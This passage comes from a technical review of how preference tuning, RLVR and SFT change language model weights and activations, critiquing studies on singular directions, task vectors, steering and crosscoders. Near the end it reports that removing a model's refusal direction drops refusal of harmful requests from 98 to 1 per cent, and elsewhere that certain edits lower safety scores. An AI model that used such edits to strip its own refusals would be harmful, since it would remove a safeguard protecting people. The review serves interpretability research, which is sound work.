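| Full update, multiplied by the factors used for the strongest directions | 77.6 |
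| Strongest direction, original strength | 75.2 |
| Strongest direction, ten times original strength | 78.5 |
| Strongest direction, rescaled to the size of the full update | 81.0 |
| Random direction of the same size | 74.1 |
| Weakest direction of the same size | 73.1 |

At its original size, the strongest direction did almost nothing and was less useful than the full update. After rescaling, it worked best of all. The random and weakest directions didn't help at the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Scaling each matrix's direction by its own factor, with a median of 2.4, worked better than multiplying them all by ten, so the balance between matrices also matters. These results come from moving an update into another model, where parts that suited the original model may interfere. They show that the direction is useful, but not how much it contributed in the original model.

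Another claim about "rank-1" RLVR updates avoids amplification but concerns a different kind of direction. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, wrote out each matrix's update as one long list of numbers at every training step, then found the single line that best fitted all the steps. Suppose a small matrix changes like this:

```
step 1:  | 0.1  0.0 |      step 2:  | 0.2  0.0 |
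         | 0.0  0.1 |               | 0.0  0.2 |
```

Both updates lie on one line, so Wei and colleagues would count one direction, but each update has two equally strong singular directions. From the first 75 steps of a 500-step run, they extrapolated the weights along a line to step 500. The resulting model scored 71.6 per cent on MATH, compared with 71.5 for the model trained for all 500 steps and 48.2 for the base model. RLVR therefore moved the weights along a nearly straight path, but an update along such a path can have any number of singular directions.

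### Why the same test fails for DPO and SFT

Cai and colleagues repeated the one-direction test on models trained in other ways. The multipliers below follow from the shares of the norm they report. Accuracy is measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and is relative to the fully trained model.

| Training | Average size of update | Multiplier | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
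| RLVR | 0.01 | 5.2 | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 8.8 | 62.3% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 9.6 | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 13.0 | 2.5% |
| Distillation on another model's answers | 21.24 | 7.9 | 1.5% |

They interpret the contrast as a special property of reinforcement learning, which concentrates its improvement in one direction while SFT and distillation spread theirs over many. But the accuracies fall in exactly the order in which the updates grow, so update size could also explain the contrast. Multiplying part of a tiny update by five changes the weights only slightly, while putting the full size of an SFT update, about a thousand times larger, into one direction of every matrix changes them drastically.

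The SFT score suggests that this change broke the model. The one-direction SFT model can't have solved more than 2.5 per cent of the problems, yet Wei and colleagues measured 73.9 per cent on MATH for the same base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. If the direction had only left out what the model learned in SFT, the model would have kept most of that ability. The test therefore doesn't show how many directions SFT needs. Testing the same directions at their original strength would be more informative.

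The DPO result is the most relevant to preference tuning. That model also started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and its training pairs concerned steps in mathematical solutions. Its one-direction version reached an absolute accuracy of at most 62 per cent. This may be below the base model's score, but the two scores come from groups that used different prompts and problem sets. Keeping the strongest half of the directions raised relative accuracy to 88 per cent, and keeping 90 per cent of them raised it to 93. Together with Zhang and colleagues' head-only models, this suggests that a few strong directions are not enough to reproduce what a model learns from DPO.

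### What the discarded directions do

If one direction is enough for mathematics after RLVR, the others could be noise, or they could affect something that mathematics tests don't measure. The implicit reward overfitting study examined this by discarding the other directions during training. Every ten steps of GRPO, the researchers kept only the strongest direction of the accumulated update. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on GSM8K this way.

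Both models earned clearly lower rewards during training than with ordinary GRPO, but their accuracy on held-out problems was only slightly lower. The researchers conclude that the discarded directions help a model earn rewards on its training problems but not on new ones, which they call implicit reward overfitting. That conclusion depends on how often the model saw each problem, because the reward for a batch comes from answers the model writes before it trains on that batch. A problem it has never seen is therefore effectively a test problem. Unless problems recurred often, the gap between the two drops may have come from differences in how the researchers sampled or scored the answers.

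The same researchers also took five fully trained models and kept only the strongest direction of each update, which they rescaled. On tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and safety, 16 of the 20 scores fell. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, instruction-following dropped from 53.4 to 46.7 per cent and safety from 86.6 to 82.2 per cent. Three of the four increases came from a Llama model trained with both SFT and RLVR.

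The researchers conclude that the weaker directions preserve a model's other abilities, but the base model has those abilities without any update, so the weaker directions needn't store them. Amplifying the remaining direction may have caused the damage. One RLVR model scored 77.4 per cent on safety, and its one-direction version scored 73.2. The RLVR model appears to have started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 78.3. If it did, the amplified direction made the model less safe than no update. Testing the direction at its original strength would show whether the damage came from amplifying it or from losing the others.

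After SFT, removing weak directions can have the opposite effect. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks and checked nine other benchmarks for damage. In one severe case, the Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent after training on medical questions.

To repair the models, Abro and Tahir kept only the singular directions above an estimated noise level and left them at their original strength. They estimated the noise from the median singular value, which for a square matrix puts the cutoff at about 2.9 times the median. This cut is much more severe than Timber's, the method from Wu and colleagues. In one Llama matrix, they kept only 30 of 3,072 directions. On average, the repair undid 81 per cent of the damage on benchmarks that had got worse, kept 73 per cent of the gains on benchmarks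 that had improved, and retained 97 per cent of the accuracy on the target task. It also restored some safety behaviour. Training the Llama model on a pronoun-resolution task had lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 88.0 to 75.5 per cent, and the repair raised it to 84.0 per cent.

Abro and Tahir regard the discarded directions as random residue from training. This is plausible, since random changes to the weights badly damaged a model in Altaf's experiment. But removing the directions also lost about a quarter of the side gains, so at least some of them were useful.

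Shrinking the whole update, without selecting any directions, worked nearly as well in some respects. It undid 76 per cent of the damage and retained 97.5 per cent of target accuracy, so much of the repair may come from making the update smaller. Selecting strong directions helped mainly by preserving the side gains, of which uniform shrinking kept only 56 per cent. Selection did better on six of the seven tasks with Qwen, but uniform shrinking did better on four of the seven with Llama.

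### Sufficient, necessary or needed for learning

The claim that part of an update "carries" a behaviour can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Part of an update is *sufficient at the end* if adding only that part to the base model makes it behave like the trained one. After RLVR, one amplified direction per matrix is sufficient for mathematics, but not for the trained model's behaviour as a whole. For DPO, neither a single direction nor the top 16 directions have been sufficient.

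A part of the update is *necessary at the end* if the trained model loses the behaviour when researchers remove it. In Zhang and colleagues' Direct run, both the head and the tail were necessary. Removing the head lowered accuracy on familiar tasks from 22.6 per cent to 15.7, about the base model's level. Removing the tail lowered it to 0.7, even though the tail did almost nothing alone. For RLVR, a one-direction model doesn't show whether that direction is necessary, because other directions may be able to do the same job. To find out, researchers would need to delete the strongest direction from the trained model and leave the rest at their original strength.

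Part of an update is *needed while learning* if a model can't acquire the behaviour when training excludes that part. RLVR doesn't seem to need the weaker directions for mathematics, since rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning and the periodic replacement barely lowered test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest DPO does need them, but ordinary LoRA runs at rank 16 and rank 64 on the same preference data would be a cleaner test.

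## Does each capability have its own direction in the update?

Researchers have not yet found a direction in a preference-tuning update that serves only fact selection, logical chaining or tool use. The closest result comes from supervised fine-tuning, where removing one direction per matrix brought back facts that a model seemed to have forgotten, but those directions also held part of what the model had just learned. The evidence on chaining concerns a model's whole weights rather than its updates, and the evidence on tool use comes mostly from single training steps and from comparisons between specialised models. Singular value decomposition can also hide the separation between capabilities.

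### Why a singular direction can mix two skills

Singular value decomposition works on one matrix at a time and always returns perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. The skills a model learns don't have to match these directions, because two skills may respond to similar input patterns, and one skill may depend on many matrices.

Suppose that training adds two skills to a small matrix. Skill A responds to the input pattern e₁ = (1, 0) and adds the same pattern to the output. Skill B does the same with w = (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60° to e₁. The update is e₁e₁ᵀ + wwᵀ:

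```
| 1  0 |  +  | 0.25  0.43 |  =  | 1.25  0.43 |
| 0  0 |     | 0.43  0.75 |     | 0.43  0.75 |
```

The singular values of the sum are 1.5 and 0.5. The stronger direction lies at 30°, halfway between skill A and skill B, and the weaker direction lies at 120°, so neither matches either skill.

We can measure a skill by giving the matrix that skill's input pattern and seeing how much of the same pattern comes out. The response is 1.25 for both skills, with 1 coming from the skill itself and 0.25 from the other one. Removing the stronger direction cuts both responses to 0.125, while removing the weaker one lowers them to 1.125. A researcher who ran these two tests would conclude that one direction serves both skills and the other does very little, even though training had added two separate skills. Deleting skill A would leave responses of 0.25 for A and 1 for B, but removing a singular direction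 can't produce that result.

The decomposition recovers the skills if they are perpendicular and differ in strength. When perpendicular skills are equally strong, any perpendicular pair of directions fits the update equally well, and a little noise determines which pair the decomposition returns.

In a full model, there is also no reason to expect the strongest directions in different matrices, such as those in early and late layers, to serve the same capability. Yet many experiments remove or keep all of these directions at once, so failing to separate two capabilities this way is weak evidence that they share the same mechanism.

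### Comparing updates from different tasks

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training copies of a model on different tasks and comparing the resulting updates. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) traces this approach to Ilharco and colleagues, who in 2023 treated the whole difference between a fine-tuned model and its base as a "task vector". Adding several task vectors to the base model can give it several skills, and subtracting one can make it worse at the corresponding task.

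Updates for different tasks often interfere with one another when they are added together, which would not happen if every task had its own directions. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) describes a method, task singular vectors, that measures this interference by comparing the singular vectors of different tasks' updates. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that when the method was used on image models, compressing each update by a factor equal to the number of tasks preserved 99 per cent of accuracy, and reducing the overlap between tasks improved merged models for 8, 14 and 20 tasks. Each task therefore needed only a small part of its update, but these parts still overlapped across tasks.

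A low cosine between two updates doesn't mean that they give a model different capabilities. McClendon used reinforcement learning to train two LoRA copies of Qwen3 8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. One copy trained on the easiest tasks and the other on tasks of medium difficulty. The cosine between their updates was only 0.06 to 0.10, although both had learned the same kind of work. McClendon also warns that two updates can have a low cosine overall even when their strongest directions overlap heavily.

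Capabilities might separate by layer instead of by direction. In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, Wu and Lee (2025) scaled each layer of a task vector separately, strengthening layers that seemed specific to the task and weakening those that seemed to hold general instruction-following. They report better results than earlier methods for combining tasks and for removing one.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, looked for abilities in individual channels. A channel is one number in the output of a matrix, which the model computes from one row of weights. The researchers gave the same mathematics and science texts, in 11 languages, to a general Qwen2.5 7B model and a version specialised in mathematics. For each combination of language and subject, they selected the 1 per cent of channels whose activations differed most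 between the two models. They concluded that these channels are largely separate for different abilities, but the overlaps suggest that language matters much more than subject:

| Overlap of selected channels | English mathematics | Arabic mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| English science | 67.6% | 31.3% |
| Arabic science | 21.0% | 80.9% |

Mathematics and science in the same language shared most of their channels, while English and Arabic mathematics shared only about 25 per cent.

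Jin, Zhou and colleagues also selected the 1 per cent of channels whose weights differed most between the two models. Only 3.8 to 5.6 per cent of the channels selected by activation were in this group, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. The largest weight changes therefore do not reliably show where the model processes a subject differently.

### Fact selection

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested how single directions affect fact recall. They taught OLMo 2 1B new facts through supervised fine-tuning and tracked its recall of 422 facts from pretraining. In one run, the new facts linked invented people to randomly chosen companies, cities, countries and languages. In another, the new facts were the manufacturers of real products. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to any tracked old fact.

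At several points during training, the researchers removed the strongest singular direction from the update of each of 112 matrices and tested the model. They then restored the weights before continuing, so the edits did not affect training. Each removed direction held about 15 per cent of a typical update's energy. The model had answered 87 per cent of the old facts correctly before fine-tuning. These are its accuracies afterwards, in per cent:

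| New facts | Training step | Old facts | Old facts, direction removed | New facts | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

As a control, the researchers removed a random rank-one matrix of the same size from each update. Accuracy on the old facts did not change.

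The model had therefore kept most of the facts it appeared to have forgotten. Palit and colleagues attribute the loss to a shift common to all the new facts. While learning them, the model raises the probability of the new answers in general, even for questions about old facts. They saw this more clearly in a small model they trained from scratch, with the possible answers split into two halves. After fine-tuning on facts whose answers all came from one half, the model recalled only 12 per cent of the old facts with answers in the other half. But for 86 per cent of those old facts, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half.

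One direction per matrix can therefore strongly affect which stored facts a model can produce. But removing that direction at step 400 also removed some of the new learning, cutting recall of the facts about invented people from 90 to 40 per cent. The edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. When both models recalled 66 per cent of the product facts, the edited model recalled 79 per cent of the old facts, compared with 72 per cent for the unedited model.

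The random control is weak because a random input pattern barely overlaps with the activations that real text produces. Removing the second-strongest direction or shrinking the whole update slightly would be a stricter comparison. The experiment also measured only how well the model recalled facts and predicted ordinary text, so the same direction might affect reasoning too.

Reinforcement learning can also improve access to stored facts. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on questions it had answered wrongly. The subject and answer of each question never appeared together in a large collection of text, so the model had probably not seen the facts before. The researchers then tested it on facts that are common in text but that it had also failed to recall. The test facts involved different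 relations from the training facts, so the model could not get the test answers by learning the training answers.

Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0 to 10.1 per cent after reinforcement learning, but only to 1.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. Most of the difference came from letting the model keep making new attempts. Accuracy reached 9.6 per cent when the researchers trained the model on its own correct answers and regularly collected new ones, but only 2.4 per cent when they used a single fixed set.

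Models trained to reason often recall a fact in stages. For example, to identify a medical procedure from its code, they first recall the chapter of the coding system, then the range of codes, then the procedure. Models without this training also improved when the researchers told them to work this way. On a test of medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 trailed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 23.7 points when both answered directly, but by only 7.5 points when both worked in stages.

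Recalling a fact in this way is also a form of chaining, because each recalled item helps the model find the next. Fact selection and chaining may share some of the same mechanisms. If so, no pair of directions would separate them completely. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues did not test directions in the weights, so it isn't known which part of the update improved recall.

### Logical chaining

Two studies have tried to separate reasoning from other capabilities in a model's weights, but neither examined a fine-tuning update. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) sorted the contents of weight matrices by curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for directions the model uses for many of them and low for directions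 it uses for only a few.

For each matrix, the researchers found the main patterns vⱼ in the incoming activations, with strengths μⱼ. They also found the main patterns uᵢ in the gradients at the output, with strengths λᵢ. (A gradient shows how a small change would affect the prediction error.) They then wrote the matrix as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ,

where the curvature of each piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ. In three layers of OLMo 2 7B, they kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. These are the shares of its original scores that the edited model retained:

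| Type of task | Score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on rarely mentioned facts than on common ones. Its accuracy fell by 78 per cent when naming a company's chief executive but barely changed when naming a country's largest city.

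These results suggest that logical reasoning depends less on the low-curvature pieces than arithmetic and fact recall do. But the logic tasks may just tolerate damage better, and ruling that out would require a second edit that damages logic and spares arithmetic. Measuring the share of the score retained can also make tasks with few possible answers look robust. A model that falls from 60 per cent to 50 per cent on true-or-false questions is guessing at random, yet it retains 83 per cent of its score. The experiment also could not identify a single direction for any capability, because the deleted part of each matrix contained many pieces.

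Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove capabilities one at a time. For each of 24 capabilities, they trained a rank-2 LoRA update that made Llama 3.2 1B less able to tell correct answers from wrong ones, with a penalty for affecting how the model processed ordinary text. They then tested the model on all 24 kinds of task, where its average had been 49.7 per cent before any edit:

| Capability removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Average over all tasks after (%) |
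|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 93.9 | 51.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 51.6 |
| World knowledge | 76.3 | 65.8 | 45.4 |
| Common sense reasoning | 94.9 | 56.4 | 37.9 |

Losing one capability completely would lower an average over 24 tasks by at most 4.2 points. Removing common sense reasoning lowered it by 11.8 points, so that edit must have damaged other capabilities too. The average can't show whether the 3.7-point drop after removing logical reasoning came from logic alone or from small losses elsewhere. Some edits also harmed the model's general command of language. Removing language generation raised its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, from 11 to 51.

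The update may have taught the model to prefer wrong answers in mathematics instead of removing its mathematical ability. Fu and colleagues count an answer as right if the model gives it more probability than the wrong alternative, so a model with no mathematical ability should score about 50 per cent. A score of zero suggests that the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones, because otherwise it couldn't consistently prefer the wrong ones. The logical reasoning questions are very simple. They include continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, and few of the published examples need more than one inference.

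Fu and colleagues conclude that capabilities occupy only a few dimensions, partly because updates of rank 4 and 8 removed them no more effectively than updates of rank 2. But a small change can disable a skill that depends on a much larger part of the model. They also searched only for low-rank changes, so finding one is weak evidence of how many directions the skill uses.

The claim that chaining has its own direction in an update is untested. Evidence from RLVR in mathematics is more consistent with overlap, since Cai and colleagues found that several strong directions each improved reasoning on its own.

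### Tool use

No published experiment has isolated a direction in a fine-tuning update that carries tool use. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents*. They studied two models that answer questions about images using tools for cropping, searching and running code. They decomposed each model's update and used gradients, rather than singular values, to rank directions by how strongly they affected the probability of starting a tool call. In each matrix, 64 directions, less than 2 per cent of those available, held 88 per cent of the gradients' energy in one model and 97 per cent in the other.

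This shows that the gradients for tool calls are concentrated, but it provides little evidence about the update. In a square matrix, the output patterns of a full set of singular directions span every possible output, so ranking combinations of them by gradient gives the same 64 directions whatever the update was. Researchers would need the same measurement for other kinds of text to find out whether the gradients for tool calls are unusually concentrated.

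Seo and colleagues used these directions to add three new tools, for reading text, detecting objects and estimating depth. They trained a LoRA update for each tool within the tool-calling directions, but kept it perpendicular to the directions that most affected the choice between existing tools. On a benchmark that relies on the original cropping tool, accuracy fell from 81.7 to 80.6 per cent after all three additions, compared with a fall to 75.9 per cent with ordinary LoRA training. The method protected the new tools less well. Adding depth estimation lowered accuracy on the object-detection task from 50.6 to 35.6 per cent, while ordinary LoRA training lowered it only to 47.1 per cent.

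Tool use and reasoning seem to need different changes to the weights. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions by combining written reasoning with searches. In Qwen2.5 3B, the gradients from reasoning tokens were nearly perpendicular to those from tool-call tokens, while gradients from the same type of token pointed in similar directions across different answers. Training separate LoRA updates for reasoning and tool-call tokens also gave better results than training one shared update.

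Li and colleagues conclude that the two capabilities compete when they share weights, because training has to compromise between their gradients. But perpendicular gradients don't conflict over a single small step. If g and h are the two gradients and g·h = 0, then

g·(g + h) = g·g,

so a step along their sum improves the first capability as much as a step along g alone. Any competition must come from larger steps or build up over many of them. Tool calls also follow a strict syntax that ordinary reasoning does not, so some of the difference between the gradients may reflect format.

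Comparisons between specialised models are harder to interpret. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training changed 3.2 per cent of the weights in the coding model, 46.2 per cent in the tool-use model and 54.3 per cent in a model for long documents. Of the weights that changed in the tool-use model, 40.8 per cent did not change in either of the others. Adding only these changes to the starting model improved tool use considerably and hardly harmed the other skills.

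The weights that changed only in the tool-use model are not necessarily specialised for tool use. If the three models had changed weights independently, about 44 per cent of the tool-use model's changes would have been unique to it, close to the actual 40.8 per cent. The unique changes may therefore be little different from a random selection of the whole update. Adewuyi and colleagues found that training a random 1 per cent of weights can be enough to learn a task, so a random 40.8 per cent of the tool-use update might have worked just as well.

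Studies of activations have located tool use more precisely. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026), strengthening one activation pattern in a model trained to use tools raised the share of responses that named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), replacing a model's activations at one position in one layer made it call a tool on every test prompt. But many matrices contribute to an activation pattern, so these results don't identify a direction in the update. Some of the patterns may also have existed before fine-tuning. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) finds that a base model's activations can indicate the right tool even when the model rarely calls it correctly, and leaves open which training stage builds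 the mechanism.

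## What changes in the model's internal activity?

Preference tuning changes nearly every direction of a model's weight matrices, but much of its effect on activations may lie along a few directions. Researchers have reproduced part of what DPO does, and most of what some RLVR runs do, by adding vectors to the activations of a model without that training. This is good evidence that the model already had much of the necessary ability before this training, but weaker evidence that the training changed only its style.

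### How many weight directions can produce one shift

An update affects a model only through the activations that text produces. Take the small matrix from the first section, which has two singular directions, and suppose that real text only ever gives it inputs close to multiples of (1, 1):

```
ΔW = | 0.3   0.3 |      input (2, 1.9)  →  change (1.17,  0.01)
     | 0.1  −0.1 |      input (3, 3.1)  →  change (1.83, −0.01)
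```

The update has full rank, but almost all of the change is in the first output. In general, if the inputs are the columns of a matrix X, the changes in the outputs are the columns of ΔWX, whose rank can't exceed the rank of X.

A similar effect occurs if all the activations have a large part in common. Write each input as x = m + d, where m is the average activation and d is what is particular to the text. Then

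ΔWx = ΔWm + ΔWd.

The first term is the same for every text, so it acts like a steering vector. If m is much larger than d, this term can dominate the change even when ΔW has thousands of directions.

Later layers can narrow the effect further, because they may barely respond to some of the changes they receive. But even if ΔWd is a tiny share of the total, it could still determine which of two facts the model gives.

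### Patching and steering

Activation patching tests whether the activations at a particular place affect the answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to find where models process facts:

1. Run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a matching false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
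3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activations at one layer and one token with those stored in step 1.

If the model now answers "TRUE", the replaced activations carry information that decides the answer. Researchers repeat the third step for every layer and token. They can also patch activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model, but a patch at layer 8 includes the effects of every earlier layer, so it doesn't show which layer's weights fine-tuning changed.

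A steering vector v with strength α changes the activations h to h + αv. To find v, researchers commonly average the activations over texts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. They can also train v directly. To remove a direction r of length 1, they subtract the part of h that lies along it, which gives h − (r·h)r.

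### DPO as a single steering vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO itself amounts to adding one steering vector. Their derivation starts from the final layer, where the model scores each possible next token w by multiplying the activations h by that token's output vector e(w). The log-probability of the token is

log π(w|x) = h·e(w) − log Z,

where Z adds up the exponentials of all the scores, so that the probabilities sum to 1. For a preferred token a and a rejected token b, Z cancels:

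log π(a|x) − log π(b|x) = h·(e(a) − e(b)).

The gradient of DPO's loss with respect to h is therefore a negative number times e(a) − e(b), so moving h in the direction of e(a) − e(b) lowers the loss.

The vector depends on the two tokens. A pair that prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" gives a different direction from one that prefers "Sorry" to "Sure". Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that the identity therefore doesn't imply a common direction across examples. They also note that for whole answers it holds exactly only at the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts. Each has its own activations, so Z no longer cancels, and the log-probability of an answer becomes a sum over positions:

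log π(y|x) = Σₜ [hₜ·e(yₜ) − log Zₜ].

Each hₜ has its own gradient, which depends on the next token in that answer and on the tokens the model expected.

The identity follows from the design of the output layer, so it applies to any kind of training. For example, making a correct digit more likely than a wrong one also moves h along the difference between their token vectors. The derivation therefore can't show that DPO is shallow.

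Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and recorded one final-layer activation vector for each held-out prompt before and after training. They then averaged the shifts between the two vectors. Most shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average, so about 85 to 92 per cent of their squared length lay along it. The second singular value of the matrix of shifts was typically less than a tenth of the first, so the remaining 8 to 15 per cent must be spread over many weak directions.

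Adding the shared direction to the base model's activations improved its alignment ratings and reduced toxicity, but adding too much made the text worse. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's activations nearly restored the base model's behaviour. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave without changing what it believes.

The reversal adds little evidence beyond the cosine measurement, because subtracting the average from nearly identical shifts must bring the activations close to where they started. Raina and colleagues also treat the average shift and e(a) − e(b) as the same vector, although e(a) − e(b) varies from pair to pair. If the activations have a large part in common, almost any training could produce a shared shift. Repeating the measurement on a model trained on Wikipedia articles would show how much of the result is specific to preferences.

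DPO can also train changes that vary with the text. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train low-rank adapters on many behaviours at once. The average shift followed an ordinary steering vector more closely for some behaviours than for others.

### Do a few layers carry the preference?

To find the layers that carry the preference signal, Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, patched activations from Llama 3.2 1B-Instruct into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much more the base model favoured the preferred answer in 80 pairs. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. Patching in a reconstruction of the tuned activations from four directions had almost the same effect as patching in the full activations (161.6 against 160.3, in units of log-probability).

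There are several reasons to doubt that this locates preference tuning in a few directions of one layer:

- Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, while a figure labels it a DPO model. Either way, the comparison covers everything between the base and finished models.
- The text puts the four directions' share of the variance at about 15 per cent, but a table gives 98.6 per cent. If the table is right, the reconstruction was almost a copy of the original, so its success is unsurprising.
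- A regression across layers picked out layer 8 alone, but with a negative coefficient (−0.18). Larger changes at that layer went with smaller gains.
- An average effect of 160 is very large for a preference between two answers. The measure adds up log-probabilities over whole answers, so a patch that made all text less likely would count as an improvement whenever the rejected answer was longer.

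### Many neurons and one direction

Research on toxicity shows in more detail what DPO changes. Each layer contains neurons, each of which responds to one input pattern and adds one output pattern, scaled by how active the neuron is. In GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, Lee, Bai and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) found neurons whose output patterns promote insults and swear words. They trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

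DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. The neurons became less active because small changes throughout the model moved their inputs away from the patterns that trigger them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it, and they could restore the behaviour by reactivating those neurons.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that these neurons explain only a small part of the effect. In four models, they set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO and left the rest of the original model alone. They also tried steering, by subtracting a toxicity direction from the final layer. These are the toxicity scores:

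| Model | Original | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to the toxicity direction fell during DPO, which is 52 to 58 per cent of all neurons. Some of these promoted toxicity and became less active, while others counteracted it and became more active. Yang and colleagues did not patch the neurons whose contribution rose, so it isn't surprising that the patch sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

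Steering along a single direction achieved 50 to 94 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. A change spread over half of a model's neurons can therefore have much of its effect along one direction. But a model can become less toxic mainly by choosing different words, so these experiments provide little evidence about factual knowledge or multi-step reasoning.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Du and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with the SFT version of Tülu 3 and with Meta's finished instruct model. Maps of where patching affected factual answers were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Neither comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning.

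The activations themselves did change. Tuned models could almost always use activations patched in from the base model, but patching in the other direction often failed. This suggests that tuned models also represent facts in ways the base model can't use.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed nearly the same after fine-tuning. A classifier trained on the base model's activations was about as accurate on the instruct model's activations as a classifier trained on those activations directly, with differences of less than 4 points on six sets of statements. The statements were mostly simple claims, such as which country a city is in. The experiment doesn't show how models choose between several relevant facts.

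Refusal changed much more. The instruct model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered that to 1 per cent, removing the SFT model's lowered it to 36 per cent, and removing the base model's lowered it only to 95 per cent.

### Features that seem new

A broader way to compare two models is to list the concepts that each one represents. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models and gives every feature two directions, one for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder*, a version designed for narrow fine-tuning, introduced in 2026, compares their lengths with the ratio

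R = ‖d(base)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖).

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that only the tuned model does.

This comparison can show differences that don't exist. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways the standard method, which penalises long directions, can make a concept look new when the base model already represents it. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can shrink its direction to zero. The base model may also represent the same concept through a combination of other features.

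To detect these errors, researchers measured how well each supposedly new feature could reconstruct the base model's activations. The standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and most of them showed at least one of the two errors. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, without penalising length, largely avoided both.

Some chat-specific features remained, including ones for false information, personal questions and different triggers for refusal. Minder and colleagues also found that such features helped explain differences between the two models' predictions. Chat training therefore seems to add some representations, although this study examined only one middle layer and the combined effect of all the post-training.

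### Lending a base model a sense of timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model can already carry out the steps that a reasoning model uses. They built a hybrid of the two:

1. They sorted sentences from the reasoning model's solutions into categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, using a very small sparse autoencoder.
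2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write such a sentence.
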